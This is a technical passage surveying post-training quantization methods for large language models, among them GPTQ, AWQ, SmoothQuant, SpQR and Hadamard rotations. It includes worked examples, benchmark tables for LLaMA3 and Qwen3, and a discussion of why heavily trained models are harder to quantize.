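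László Babai published an approximate method for this problem in 1986. It divides the lattice into parallel planes, projects the target onto the nearest one, and repeats this within that plane. Chen and colleagues prove that GPTQ gives the same result as Babai's method if GPTQ processes the columns in reverse order and Babai's method skips its preliminary search for shorter basis vectors. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) gives a separate, shorter proof.

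In the two-weight example, the arrows have length 1 and are about 26 degrees apart, and the planes are parallel lines. Rounding the first weight to 0 selects the line of all multiples of the second arrow. The point on that line closest to the target is 0.76 times the second arrow, so GPTQ's adjustment is the same as Babai's projection.

This connection implies an upper limit on GPTQ's loss. Each projection moves the target by at most half the distance between neighbouring planes, and the moves are at right angles to each other, so the loss is the sum of their squared lengths. In the example, the lines are √0.19 apart and the points on each line are 1 apart, so the loss can't exceed (0.19 + 1)/4, or about 0.30. GPTQ's loss of 0.088 is well below this limit, while round-to-nearest's loss of 0.608 exceeds it.

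The limit depends on the order in which GPTQ rounds the columns. Many implementations now start with the columns that have the largest diagonal entries in the Hessian, while many unrounded weights remain to compensate for the error. In one block of Qwen3-8B, assuming equal scales, this order lowered the limit relative to a random order by about 37% for the query, key and value matrices, 49% for the gate and up matrices, and only 8% for the down-projection.

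The guarantee fails when the grid has a largest and smallest value, because an adjustment can push a weight beyond that range, and clipping it can leave a large error. Chen and colleagues tested a version of GPTQ called HPTQ, which allows integers of any size and stores the common ones with short codes. At an average of 3.125 bits per weight, it lowered Qwen3-8B's perplexity from GPTQ's 12.77 to 10.34, against 9.73 for the 16-bit model, and raised its MMLU score from 65.8% to 71.0%. Most of the perplexity improvement came from the more flexible storage, since round-to-nearest reached 10.75 with the same kind of codes. Compensating for rounding errors matters far more at 2.125 bits, where round-to-nearest with these codes had a perplexity of 593 and HPTQ had 13.97.

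### Errors inherited from earlier layers

GPTQ's objective covers a single layer. By the time the method reaches the later layers, quantization of the earlier ones has already changed the activations from X to X̃, and the difference tends to grow with depth. GPTQ computes H from the changed activations, but it tries to reproduce X̃W, which is what the original weights would make of the damaged input. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GPTAQ*, aim for the original output instead:

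$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|XW-\tilde X\hat W\|^2$$

GPTAQ adds a second term to each adjustment, which shifts the remaining weights to offset the inherited error. It takes about 20 extra lines of code. On LLaMA-3-70B with 4-bit weights and activations, after a rotation had spread out the outliers, it reduced perplexity from 9.44 to 6.93. Average accuracy on six short tests, mostly of common sense and simple science, rose from 62.4% to 69.1%, still far below the 16-bit model's 80.4%. When only the weights of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct were quantized, to 3 bits, the gain was smaller, from 62.5% to 63.8% on eight tests.

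Part of GPTAQ's 4-bit gain over GPTQ comes from the order of the steps. Li and colleagues quantize the activations before they adjust the weights, whereas GPTQ users normally quantize them afterwards. On LLaMA-3-8B, GPTAQ beat ordinary GPTQ by 2.5 points, but by only 1.0 point when GPTQ used the same order.

*Qronos* (Zhang, Colbert and colleagues, 2025) has the same target but uses a different method. It chooses the first weight and adjusts all the others to compensate for the whole difference between X and X̃. Zhang and colleagues prove that every later step can then be an ordinary GPTQ step on the changed activations. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) derives a formula for the remaining error, in which the inherited part shrinks to what adjusting the weights after the first cannot remove. Qronos has to run the calibration text through both the original and the quantized model,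 which made quantization 9 to 20% slower on Qwen3 models.

### The first-order term

In *First-Order Error Matters*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues question dropping the gradient from the Taylor expansion. The gradient may be close to zero at the original weights, but it may not stay that way as GPTQ moves the remaining weights away from their original values. Their method, FOEM, estimates the new gradient from how far each weight has moved. After simplification, the main change is that every step also pulls the remaining weights a tenth of the way back toward their original values.

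FOEM works, but its explanation is debatable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given the weights already rounded, GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to minimize the layer error. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so the layer objective has no first-order term for FOEM to restore. FOEM's pull toward the original weights may instead help by keeping GPTQ from overfitting the calibration sample.

Both studies quantized the weights of Llama-3-8B to 3 bits and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles:

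| Setting | 16 bits | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ | GPTAQ | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, one scale per 128 weights | 6.13 | 13.10 | 9.86 | 8.92 | 8.32 (FOEM) |
| Zhang and colleagues, one scale per output | 5.9 | about 30,000 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 9.3 (Qronos) |
| Zhang and colleagues, one scale per output, after a Hadamard rotation | 5.9 | about 100 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 (Qronos) |

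The first two rows show how much the grid matters. Round-to-nearest makes the model unusable when each output has a single scale but leaves it partly usable with groups of 128. FOEM and Qronos can't be compared directly from these rows because their scales and calibration text differ. Zheng and colleagues calibrated on C4, while Zhang and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2 itself, which probably improves the results of every method in their rows except round-to-nearest.

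In the third row, a Hadamard rotation spreads extreme values over many weights before rounding. Plain GPTQ then reaches 8.6, better than Qronos without the rotation. According to Jokar, this is because better rounding can't change the range of values that a shared scale has to cover.

Lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps more of its knowledge. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPTAQ had lower perplexity than GPTQ but also a lower MMLU score, 53.8% against 55.4%. FOEM scored 56.1% and the 16-bit model 64.9%, so even the best of the three methods lost almost nine points. At 4 bits, the choice of method hardly matters for this model. GPTQ and FOEM both had a perplexity of 6.54 and an MMLU score of 63.2%, and in the other study's test without a rotation, Qronos's perplexity was only 0.1 lower than GPTQ's.

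### The final loss and the calibration text

The layer objective counts an error in any output, at any token, as equally bad. Some outputs hardly affect the model's prediction, while others can change it completely. *GuidedQuant* (2025) therefore multiplies each output error by the gradient of the final loss with respect to that output. In GPTQ, this amounts to giving each token its own weight in the Hessian:

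$$H = \sum_t s_t\, x_t x_t^\top$$

Here x_t holds the activations of token t, and s_t is large when the layer's outputs at that token strongly affect the loss. Computing s_t requires a backward pass through the whole model. Strictly, each output needs its own Hessian, but that would take too much memory, so groups of outputs share one. *REAL-Q* (2026) uses four groups per layer and notes that sharing makes the Hessian less accurate and loses information about how the outputs interact.

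All these methods depend on the calibration text. If the two channels in the example were uncorrelated in users' text, GPTQ's (0, 1) would have a loss of 0.52, and round-to-nearest's (0, 0) only 0.32. If the calibration text were web pages, a channel with small activations there but large ones in algebra would have a small diagonal entry in H, and GPTQ would readily shift error onto its weights. Paglieri and colleagues found that even random punctuation served as calibration data, which is reassuring for 4-bit weights, but at 3 bits the errors are larger and GPTQ depends more on H.

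### Keeping sensitive weights at 16 bits

The Hessian can also identify weights that the quantizer shouldn't round at all. Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, score each weight by the layer error that would remain if the quantizer rounded it and all the other weights shifted to compensate. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$s_j = \frac{(w_j-\mathrm{quant}(w_j))^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

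A weight scores high if it lies far from a grid point, if its activations are large, or if no correlated channel can make up for it. In the two-weight example, the first weight scores 0.16 × 0.19 = 0.0304, compared with 0.16 if the second weight couldn't be adjusted. When GPTQ then rounds the second weight from 0.76 to 1, no weight is left to compensate, so this adds 0.24² = 0.0576, for a final loss of 0.088. Having fewer weights left to compensate may also explain why Dettmers and colleagues found more isolated sensitive weights among the last columns that GPTQ processes.

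In some matrices of the original LLaMA models, 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the total error. Some of these weights filled whole columns, which tended to coincide with activation outliers. Others belonged to particular attention heads or were scattered at random.

SpQR computes the scores as GPTQ proceeds and keeps every weight above a threshold at 16 bits, usually about 1% of them. It leaves these weights out when it sets the scales, so the grid for the others is finer. It quantizes the others to 3 or 4 bits in groups of 8 to 32, and quantizes the scales too, to save memory. The perplexity of LLaMA and Falcon models rose by less than 1% with SpQR. The 16-bit weights need a separate sparse multiplication, but according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), much of this extra work happens while decoding is waiting for memory, so that part adds no time.

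Another possible score is the Fisher information, which estimates the Hessian of the final loss from the average squared gradient for each weight. According to *GuidedQuant*, SqueezeLLM uses these values to decide where to place the grid points but ignores the off-diagonal entries. Diagonal scores can help identify single weights to protect, but not errors that cancel each other. In the example, a diagonal score would be 0.32 for (0, 0) and 0.52 for (0, 1), so choosing the lower score would give the worse answer.

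Each protected weight takes about 32 bits, because the format records its position as well as its value. Chen and colleagues tested a variant of SpQR on Qwen3-8B that stores at full precision whatever part of a weight overflows the grid. At 3 bits, with overflow stored for 1% of the weights, the model averaged 3.445 bits per weight and had a perplexity of 10.64, compared with 12.77 for plain GPTQ at 3.125 bits. Raising the share to 3% lowered perplexity to 10.42 but used 4.085 bits per weight. Plain 4-bit GPTQ reached 10.10 with only slightly more memory, 4.125 bits per weight.

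## Rescaling channels with AWQ and SmoothQuant, and where the standard methods collapse

GPTQ looks for good roundings on whatever grid it gets. Another approach changes the numbers before rounding them. If an engineer multiplies all the weights of one input channel by a factor s and divides that channel's activations by the same s, every product in the layer's sum keeps its value:

$$Y = XW = \big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big)$$

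Here diag(s) is a diagonal matrix with one factor per channel. The two sides are equal before rounding, and a good choice of s reduces the rounding error on the right-hand side. The division usually adds no work at run time, because the engineer can build it into the learned factors of the normalization step before the matrix.

Two widely used methods, SmoothQuant and AWQ, use this identity. SmoothQuant makes activations easier to round, and AWQ rounds the most important weights more precisely.

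### SmoothQuant

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, started from the fact that channel outliers stay in the same channels from token to token. In one layer of OPT-13B, a few channels had magnitudes above 70 for all tokens and varied little. A separate scale for each channel would therefore deal with them. In a simulation on OPT-66B, 8-bit activations with one scale per token cut the average accuracy on four simple tests from 69.5% to 32.9%, while one scale per channel kept it at 69.4%. Since chips can't multiply quickly with such scales, SmoothQuant moves them into the weights:

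$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

X_j holds the activations of channel j on a calibration text (512 sentences in the original experiments), and W_j holds the weights that multiply them. The exponent α, called the migration strength, sets how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations to the weights.

If a channel's activations peak at 100 and its weights peak at 1, rescaling can change both peaks but keeps their product at 100. With α = 0.5, s is √100/√1 = 10, and both peaks become 10. With α = 1, s is 100, so the activations peak at 1 and the weights at 100. With α = 0, s is 1 and nothing changes.

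A second, ordinary channel whose activations and weights both peak at 1 has s = 1, so smoothing doesn't change it. Before smoothing, an 8-bit grid that covers both channels' activations has a step of 100/127, or about 0.79, which leaves the ordinary channel only the values −0.79, 0 and 0.79. After smoothing with α = 0.5, the step is about 0.079 and the ordinary channel has about 25 values to use. The step for the weights becomes ten times as large, but this is tolerable at 8 bits.

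Xiao and colleagues found that α = 0.5 suited all the OPT and BLOOM models they tried. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B, whose activations have many more outliers. Shifting all the quantization difficulty onto either the weights or the activations gave poor accuracy. With the right balance, the models lost almost no accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, used half the memory and ran up to 1.56 times as fast.

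### AWQ

AWQ quantizes only the weights. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested which weights matter most. They rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, and then restored 1% of the input channels to 16 bits. Restoring the channels with the largest activations lowered perplexity to 11.39. Restoring those with the largest weights gave 22.37, barely better than no protection, and restoring random channels gave 24.23. This fits the Hessian argument, in which a channel's diagonal entry is the mean square of its activations.

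Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit channels is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them up. Rounding moves a weight by a quarter of a step on average, however large the weight is. If Δ is the step before scaling and Δ′ the step after, the error that reaches the output changes by the factor

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{1}{s}$$

Doubling a weight before quantization halves its relative error on average, as long as the scaled weight isn't the largest in its group, because the quantization step then stays the same.

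Suppose a group holds the weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.1, and the last one multiplies an activation of 20. At 3 bits the step is 0.233, so 0.1 rounds to zero and the output loses 0.1 × 20 = 2. With s = 2, the weight becomes 0.2 and the activation 10. The step is still 0.233, so the weight rounds to 0.233 and the product is 2.33, which cuts the error from 2 to 0.33. With s = 20, the weight becomes 2 and rounds exactly, but it is now the largest in the group, so the step grows to 0.667 and −0.4 rounds to −0.667.

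Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on OPT-6.7B by scaling the top 1% of channels:

| Scale s | Groups whose step changed | Average error of the scaled channels, relative to s = 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 0.804 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.676 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.519 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 0.303 | 12.36 |

At s = 4 the protected channels are more precise than at s = 2, but the others lose more than these gain.

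The full AWQ method scales each channel by the average size of its activations raised to a power α. It tries values of α between 0 and 1 on calibration text and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. It also clips the largest weights where that reduces the error. On OPT-6.7B, the method reached a perplexity of 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

AWQ needs no gradients or inverse Hessian. It takes only an average per channel from the calibration text, so it has little opportunity to overfit that text. *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that quantizing LLaMA3-8B with AWQ took 10 minutes and used 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 19 minutes and 40 gigabytes with GPTQ.

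AWQ depends on the preceding layer to absorb the division. Zhao and colleagues did not test AWQ on Mamba, a non-transformer design, because most of Mamba's matrices have no suitable layer before them. They also did not test it on mixture-of-experts models, where different tokens go to different experts and a fixed factor is harder to build in.

### Why rescaling can't remove an outlier

In the SmoothQuant example, the outlier channel's activations were originally 100 times as large as the ordinary channel's. Each doubling of that ratio reduces the precision of the ordinary values by one bit, so they lost about 6.6 bits. With α = 0.5, the activations and the weights each lose about 3.3 bits. Changing α divides the loss differently between them but can't reduce the total.

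Losing 3.3 bits leaves an 8-bit grid with more than 4 bits, but a 4-bit grid with less than 1. At 4 bits, the step for a peak of 10 is 10/7, or about 1.43, so any activation or weight that shares a scale with that peak rounds to zero if its magnitude is below about 0.71. SmoothQuant's success at 8 bits therefore gives little reason to expect it to work well at W4A4. AWQ has this problem only with weights, because it keeps activations at 16 bits, where dividing them loses almost no precision.

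Massive activations are worse, because they break the assumption that an outlier channel is large for all tokens. For example, one down-projection in LLaMA-3.2-3B receives an input value of −499. If the weights in that channel peak at 1, SmoothQuant computes s = √499, or about 22. Dividing by s shrinks the massive value to 22, which is still large enough that most of that token's other values round to zero at 4 bits. The weights in the channel are multiplied by s and grow to as much as 22. A 4-bit grid that covers them has a step of 3.2, so ordinary weights of 1 or less round to zero. These damaged weights affect every token the model reads, whereas without rescaling, a separate scale for each token would have confined the damage to the token with the massive value.

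*Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* (2026) calls this overmigration and attributes it to the maximum activation in the formula, which one extreme token can determine. Using a quantile of the activations instead, in a method that also rotates them, lowered the average error over all layers by only about a fifth, from 97.5 to 78.1. Adjusting α alone didn't help.

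By default, SmoothQuant quantizes every matrix but rescales only the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks. The down-projection sits inside the feed-forward block, so many implementations quantize its input without smoothing it, even though massive activations do the most harm there.

### The record, bit by bit

Huang and colleagues ran the standard methods on LLaMA3. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with Qwen3 a year later. The table shows their results for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base with one weight scale per output. Perplexity is on WikiText-2. "Common sense" is the average score on five multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score 35% on that average and 25% on MMLU.

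| Method | Bits | LLaMA3-8B perplexity | LLaMA3-8B common sense | Qwen3-8B-Base perplexity | Qwen3-8B-Base MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | W16A16 | 6.1 | 68.6% | 6.99 | 76.7% |
| AWQ | W4A16 | 7.1 | 67.0% | 7.73 | 73.8% |
| AWQ | W3A16 | 12.8 | 57.8% | 11.4 | 57.7% |
| AWQ | W2A16 | 820,000 | 35.5% | 13.4 million | 24.8% |
| GPTQ | W4A16 | 7.0 | 64.8% | 7.63 | 72.7% |
| GPTQ | W3A16 | 13.0 | 44.9% | not tested | not tested |
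| GPTQ | W2A16 | 57,000 | 34.9% | 4,750 | 24.5% |
| SmoothQuant | W8A8 | 6.3 | 68.3% | 7.43 | 75.5% |
| SmoothQuant | W6A6 | 7.7 | 64.6% | not tested | not tested |
| SmoothQuant | W4A8 | not tested | not tested | 12.3 | 61.6% |
| SmoothQuant | W4A4 | 4,300 | 35.5% | 15,600 | 24.8% |

Huang and colleagues didn't measure MMLU for these methods, but Zhao and colleagues did. LLaMA3-8B scored 62.2% at 16 bits. AWQ took it to 60.6% at 4 bits, 49.2% at 3 and 24.7% at 2, and GPTQ to 60.3%, 52.2% and 23.9%. (Their perplexities are close to the ones that Huang and colleagues got with groups of 128, so their 3-bit models were probably in better shape than those in the table.)

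The 2-bit and W4A4 models score at chance on every test, and some have worse perplexities than random guessing would give. LLaMA3 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so giving each the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 128,000. The 2-bit AWQ version has a perplexity of 820,000 because it assigns too much probability to the wrong tokens. Huang and colleagues also quantized LLaVA-Next-8B, a model built on LLaMA3 that describes pictures. At 2 bits it printed the same word fragment over and over. At 3 bits its descriptions were still fluent, but one contained a mistake. The picture showed several people watching one man dig, with the caption "Big companies", and the model interpreted the caption as a remark about the size of the hole.

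AWQ fails at 2 bits because its scale factors are too small to move most of the important weights to a different value on a grid of only four. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes AWQ almost the same as round-to-nearest. In the example with 0.7, −0.4 and 0.1, a symmetric 2-bit grid has only the values −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so the weight 0.1 would need a factor of more than 3.5 to round to anything but zero.

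GPTQ holds up slightly better because it adjusts other weights to compensate for the error. With groups of 128, the 2-bit GPTQ version of LLaMA3-70B had a perplexity of 11.9 and scored 45.4% on common-sense tasks, ten points above guessing, while the AWQ version was at chance. But 2-bit GPTQ with groups left Qwen3-8B-Base with an MMLU score of 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though its perplexity was only 53 and it could still produce recognizable English.

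SmoothQuant makes activations easier to quantize by making weights harder to quantize, and its W4A8 results suggest that this works badly when the weights have only 4 bits. On Qwen3-8B-Base, rounding the weights to 4 bits without smoothing lowered MMLU by 6.5 points, and SmoothQuant at 8 bits lowered it by 1.2. The W4A8 version lowered it by 15.1, about twice the sum of those losses. The combined loss exceeded the sum at all five base model sizes that Zheng and colleagues tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The likely cause is that SmoothQuant moved too much of the quantization difficulty to the weights, though differences between the two weight quantizers may contribute.

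With SmoothQuant at W4A4, all the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did no better than guessing. The larger LLaMA3-70B kept some of its ability, as its perplexity rose from 2.9 at 16 bits to 9.6 and its common-sense score fell from 75.3% to 61.6%. The older 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models also did better than LLaMA3-8B, but their perplexities, 22 for LLaMA-1 and 83 for LLaMA-2, were still far too high for use.

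Even 8-bit quantization can sharply lower a model's scores. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantized instruction-tuned Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. SmoothQuant at W8A8 lowered the 8B and 70B models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by less than a point, but the 405B model's score fell from 60.0 to 18.2. An 8-bit floating-point version of the 405B model scored 59.7, so 8 bits were enough to preserve its performance on this test. Its GSM8K score barely changed under SmoothQuant. Isolated drops like this can also come from a fault in one quantized file. The AWQ version of the 405B model, for example, lost almost 29 points on an instruction-following test but very little on most others.

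### When 3 bits is a loss and when it is a collapse

Papers on quantization use "collapse" freely, and at 3 bits the word often says too much. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a 3-bit Qwen3 loses most of the original model's advantages. Their own figures for AWQ with one scale per output depend heavily on size:

| Qwen3 base model | MMLU, 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Share of the score above chance left at 3 bits |
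|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.3% | 47.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 5% |
| 1.7B | 61.0% | 57.5% | 40.5% | 24.9% | 43% |
| 4B | 73.0% | 69.2% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 55% |
| 8B | 76.7% | 73.8% | 57.7% | 24.8% | 63% |
| 14B | 80.7% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 23.8% | 82% |

The last column subtracts 25%, the score expected from guessing, from both scores before dividing. By this measure, the smallest model collapsed at 3 bits, while the 14B model kept most of its above-chance accuracy. LLaMA3-70B did even better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 3-bit AWQ lowered its score from 75.2% to 72.8% on MMLU and from 80.1% to 73.5% on GSM8K.

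The Qwen3 study also reports a second set of AWQ results, with groups of 128, and these are worse. The 3-bit 8B model scores 36.6% instead of 57.7%, and the 14B model 43.7% instead of 70.8%. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because smaller groups fit the weights better and normally help, as they did for GPTQ in the same study and for AWQ on LLaMA3. The pattern holds for all five base models at both 4 and 3 bits, so it isn't noise. The labels on the two sets of AWQ results may have been swapped. Until someone repeats the tests, the 3-bit AWQ scores for Qwen3 are uncertain by 20 points or more. Chen and colleagues' 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on MMLU, which suggests that a 3-bit model of this size can score far above chance.

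The grid matters just as much for LLaMA3-8B. Quantized to 3 bits by GPTQ with one scale per output channel, the model scored 44.9% on common-sense tasks, only about 10 points above the 35% expected from guessing. With one scale per group of 128 weights, it scored 61.7%.

Perplexity is a poor guide to which case applies. SmoothQuant at W4A8 raised the perplexity of Qwen3-14B-Base from 6.4 to 39.6, but the model still scored 72.7% on MMLU. The 3-bit 8B model with the disputed 36.6% had a lower perplexity, 22.6. Perplexity is therefore unreliable for comparing different methods on different models, though it may be useful for comparing settings of one method on one model.

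As in Kurt's tests, 3-bit quantization hurt multi-step problem solving more than common-sense reasoning. With 3-bit AWQ, LLaMA3-8B fell from 60.1% to 55.4% on HellaSwag and from 50.9% to 21.5% on GSM8K. The model still writes sensible text and retains much of its knowledge, unlike the collapsed 2-bit versions, but it lost more than half of its accuracy on arithmetic problems. Small models can suffer similar losses at 4 bits. Lee and colleagues found that GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K score from 33.4% to 8.0% and AWQ lowered it to 18.0%, while the 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly higher than the original.

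Zhao and colleagues consider 3 bits a worthwhile target. In their tests, LLaMA2-13B at 3 bits scored 55.4% on average with GPTQ, compared with 52.9% for LLaMA2-7B at 4 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the larger model, because its 3-bit weights take about 40% more memory. Going down to 2 bits is clearly not worthwhile, because the best 2-bit version of LLaMA-65B scored lower than a 4-bit LLaMA-7B that needs less than a quarter of the memory.

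### Why newer models seem more fragile

LLaMA3-8B loses more accuracy at 3 bits than its predecessors did. With AWQ and groups of 128, perplexity rose from 5.7 to 6.5 for LLaMA-1-7B, from 5.5 to 6.2 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 6.1 to 8.2 for LLaMA3-8B. Meta trained LLaMA3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, several times as many as LLaMA-2. Zheng and colleagues report that Qwen3 degrades even more than LLaMA3, and suggest that more thorough pre-training leaves a model with fewer redundant representations to compensate for rounding errors in its weights.

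The paper's comparison of Qwen3 with LLaMA3 is less reliable than it looks, because it uses the suspicious AWQ results with groups of 128. In those results, Qwen3-8B-Base's perplexity on C4 rises from 10.4 to 23.8, while LLaMA3-8B's rises from 9.2 to 11.6. With one scale per output, Qwen3's rises only to 14.4 and LLaMA3's to 16.8, so Qwen3 degrades less. If Qwen3's labels are indeed swapped, it is more fragile than LLaMA3 in both settings, but only moderately.

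*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) provides better evidence for the training-length explanation. It trained models of several sizes on different amounts of text and then quantized them. The damage grew with the amount of data at every size, shrank as models got larger, and rose exponentially as the number of bits decreased. More data improves the original model by less and less while the damage from rounding keeps growing, so past some point further training makes the quantized model worse.

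*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion and proposed a mechanism. Early in training, each update changes the weights a lot, so the model has to work reasonably well across a range of weight values, and rounding stays within that range. Late in training, the weights hardly change, so rounding moves them outside the range they have recently covered.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) attribute the damage to changes in the learning rate rather than the amount of training data. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, and it is usually lowered toward the end of training. A model that has seen more data has usually also had its learning rate lowered further, so studies of how data affects quantization can easily confuse the two.

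To separate them, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits to hundreds of intermediate versions of openly developed models. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The damage from quantization rose quickly at the very start of training, then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage rose sharply to its highest level yet. In OLMo2, the learning rate fell slowly at first and then steeply, and the damage rose in the same pattern.

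They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens, then branched off copies at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and lowered the rate in each. All the copies ended with about the same quantization error, although some had seen several times as much text as others. They then repeated the experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision*. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, quantization damage again grew with the amount of training data. With a constant rate and a short final decrease, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter model. Before quantization, these models were at least as good as those trained with the cosine schedule.

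A peak learning rate of 0.003 also gave better low-bit models than 0.001, although quality before rounding was similar. Stronger weight decay helped a little. Averaging the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate gave a slightly worse 16-bit model than lowering the rate did, but a better 3-bit one.

Their explanation uses the Hessian from the previous section. When the learning rate fell, the curvature of the loss rose sharply, so a rounding error of the same size raised the loss more. At smaller learning rates, GPTQ's quantized weights were closer to the original weights but still had a higher loss.

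Later training stages also affect how much damage quantization does. In SmolLM3, training on long texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantization, and a stage that taught general reasoning greatly increased it. Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences then reduced it again. The developers released a mixture of 90% of the final weights and 10% of an earlier version, which was more robust than either set of weights alone. The Qwen3 tables contain weaker evidence that later training affects the damage. With 3-bit AWQ and one scale per output, the finished 1.7B, 4B and 14B models lost 24.4, 25.8 and 11.4 points on MMLU, while their base versions lost 20.5, 21.4 and 9.9.

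The evidence better supports the view that the learning rate, rather than more data by itself, makes a model fragile. SmolLM3 saw over 3,000 tokens per parameter at a constant learning rate without becoming much harder to quantize, whereas LLaMA3-8B saw about 1,900 in all. But the evidence is incomplete. Even at a constant rate, the damage rose slowly in the small models, and it still grew with data in the smallest one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also didn't examine the training runs of LLaMA3 or Qwen3.

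The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. The mechanism in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* depends on how far the weights still move late in training, which the learning rate largely controls, so it could be right even if the number of training tokens is not the cause of the damage. The difference matters mostly to developers, who can average checkpoints or choose another schedule but would hardly want to train on less text. Someone who downloads a finished model gets the effects of the lowered learning rate too, since that last stage of training also makes the 16-bit model good.

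## Rotating weights and activations with Hadamard matrices

Rescaling works on one channel at a time, so whatever it takes off a channel's activations it adds to that channel's weights. A rotation mixes the channels instead. Multiply the activations by a matrix R and the weights by its transpose, and the layer's output stays the same:

$$Y = XW = (XR)(R^\top W)$$

This works for any orthogonal matrix, because its transpose is its inverse and RRᵀ cancels. Orthogonal matrices also preserve lengths, so a rotation can even out the values in a row of activations without making the weights larger overall, which SmoothQuant can't do. The two sides are equal only in exact arithmetic. Rounding to a 4-bit grid can make them differ a lot, and the rotated side usually has the smaller error.

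### The four-value example, rotated

In a Hadamard matrix, all the entries have the same size and differ only in sign. Dividing the 4×4 version by 2 makes it orthogonal:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation turns the activations (7, 0.7, −0.4, 0.2) into (3.75, 2.85, 3.95, 3.45). Each new value is half of 7, plus or minus half of each of the other values. The sum of the squares is still 49.69, but the crest factor drops from 1.99 to 1.12, and the 4-bit step shrinks from 1 to 3.95/7, or about 0.564. The rotated values round to 3.95, 2.82, 3.95 and 3.39, which reduces the squared error from 0.29 to about 0.045. The finer step accounts for a factor of about three, and the rest comes from where these values happen to fall on the grid.

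Rotating the rounded values back gives 7.05, 0.85, −0.28 and 0.28. Without the rotation, the two smallest values rounded to zero. In a real layer, this separate step is unnecessary because the rotated weights already undo the rotation.

The same matrix turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), so it can also create an outlier where there was none. The usual remedy is to flip the signs of randomly chosen channels first, which gives a randomized Hadamard matrix. With four channels, half of the sixteen sign patterns still produce an outlier from this row, but with thousands of channels, a large outlier is extremely unlikely.

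### From √d to √(log d)

After a randomized Hadamard rotation, every value in a row of d numbers is a sum of all the original values, each with a random sign and divided by √d. Such a sum behaves much like a draw from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the row's root mean square. The chance that it exceeds t times the root mean square is at most 2e^(−t²/2). Combining this over all d values limits the expected crest factor:

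$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CF}] \le \sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$$

Before the rotation, the crest factor can be as high as √d. For a row of 4,096 activations, the rotation lowers this limit from 64 to about 4.2. Since each doubling of the crest factor uses up about one bit, the rotation recovers nearly four bits in the worst case. The result doesn't depend on which channels contain the outliers, so the rotation needs no calibration data.

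Real activations start below the worst case and gain less from rotation. Jokar measured a drop from 28 to 5 in one 3,072-by-2,048 activation matrix, worth about 2.5 bits. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a random rotation reduced the kurtosis of LLaMA-2-7B's activations from above 200 in many layers to about 3, the value for a bell curve. The method then learns the rotation from data.

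A rotation also helps less when fewer values share a scale. The crest factor of a group of 128 values can't exceed 11.3, and a rotation improves the worst case by about 1.8 bits. With groups of 32, the improvement is about one bit.

### Incoherence and what QuIP proved

The idea of rotating a language model's weights before rounding them comes from *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), which calls the desired property incoherence. An m-by-n weight matrix is μ-incoherent if

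$$\max_{i,j}|W_{ij}| \le \mu\,\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

The fraction is the root mean square of all the weights, so μ limits the crest factor of the whole matrix, and a smaller μ means a flatter matrix.

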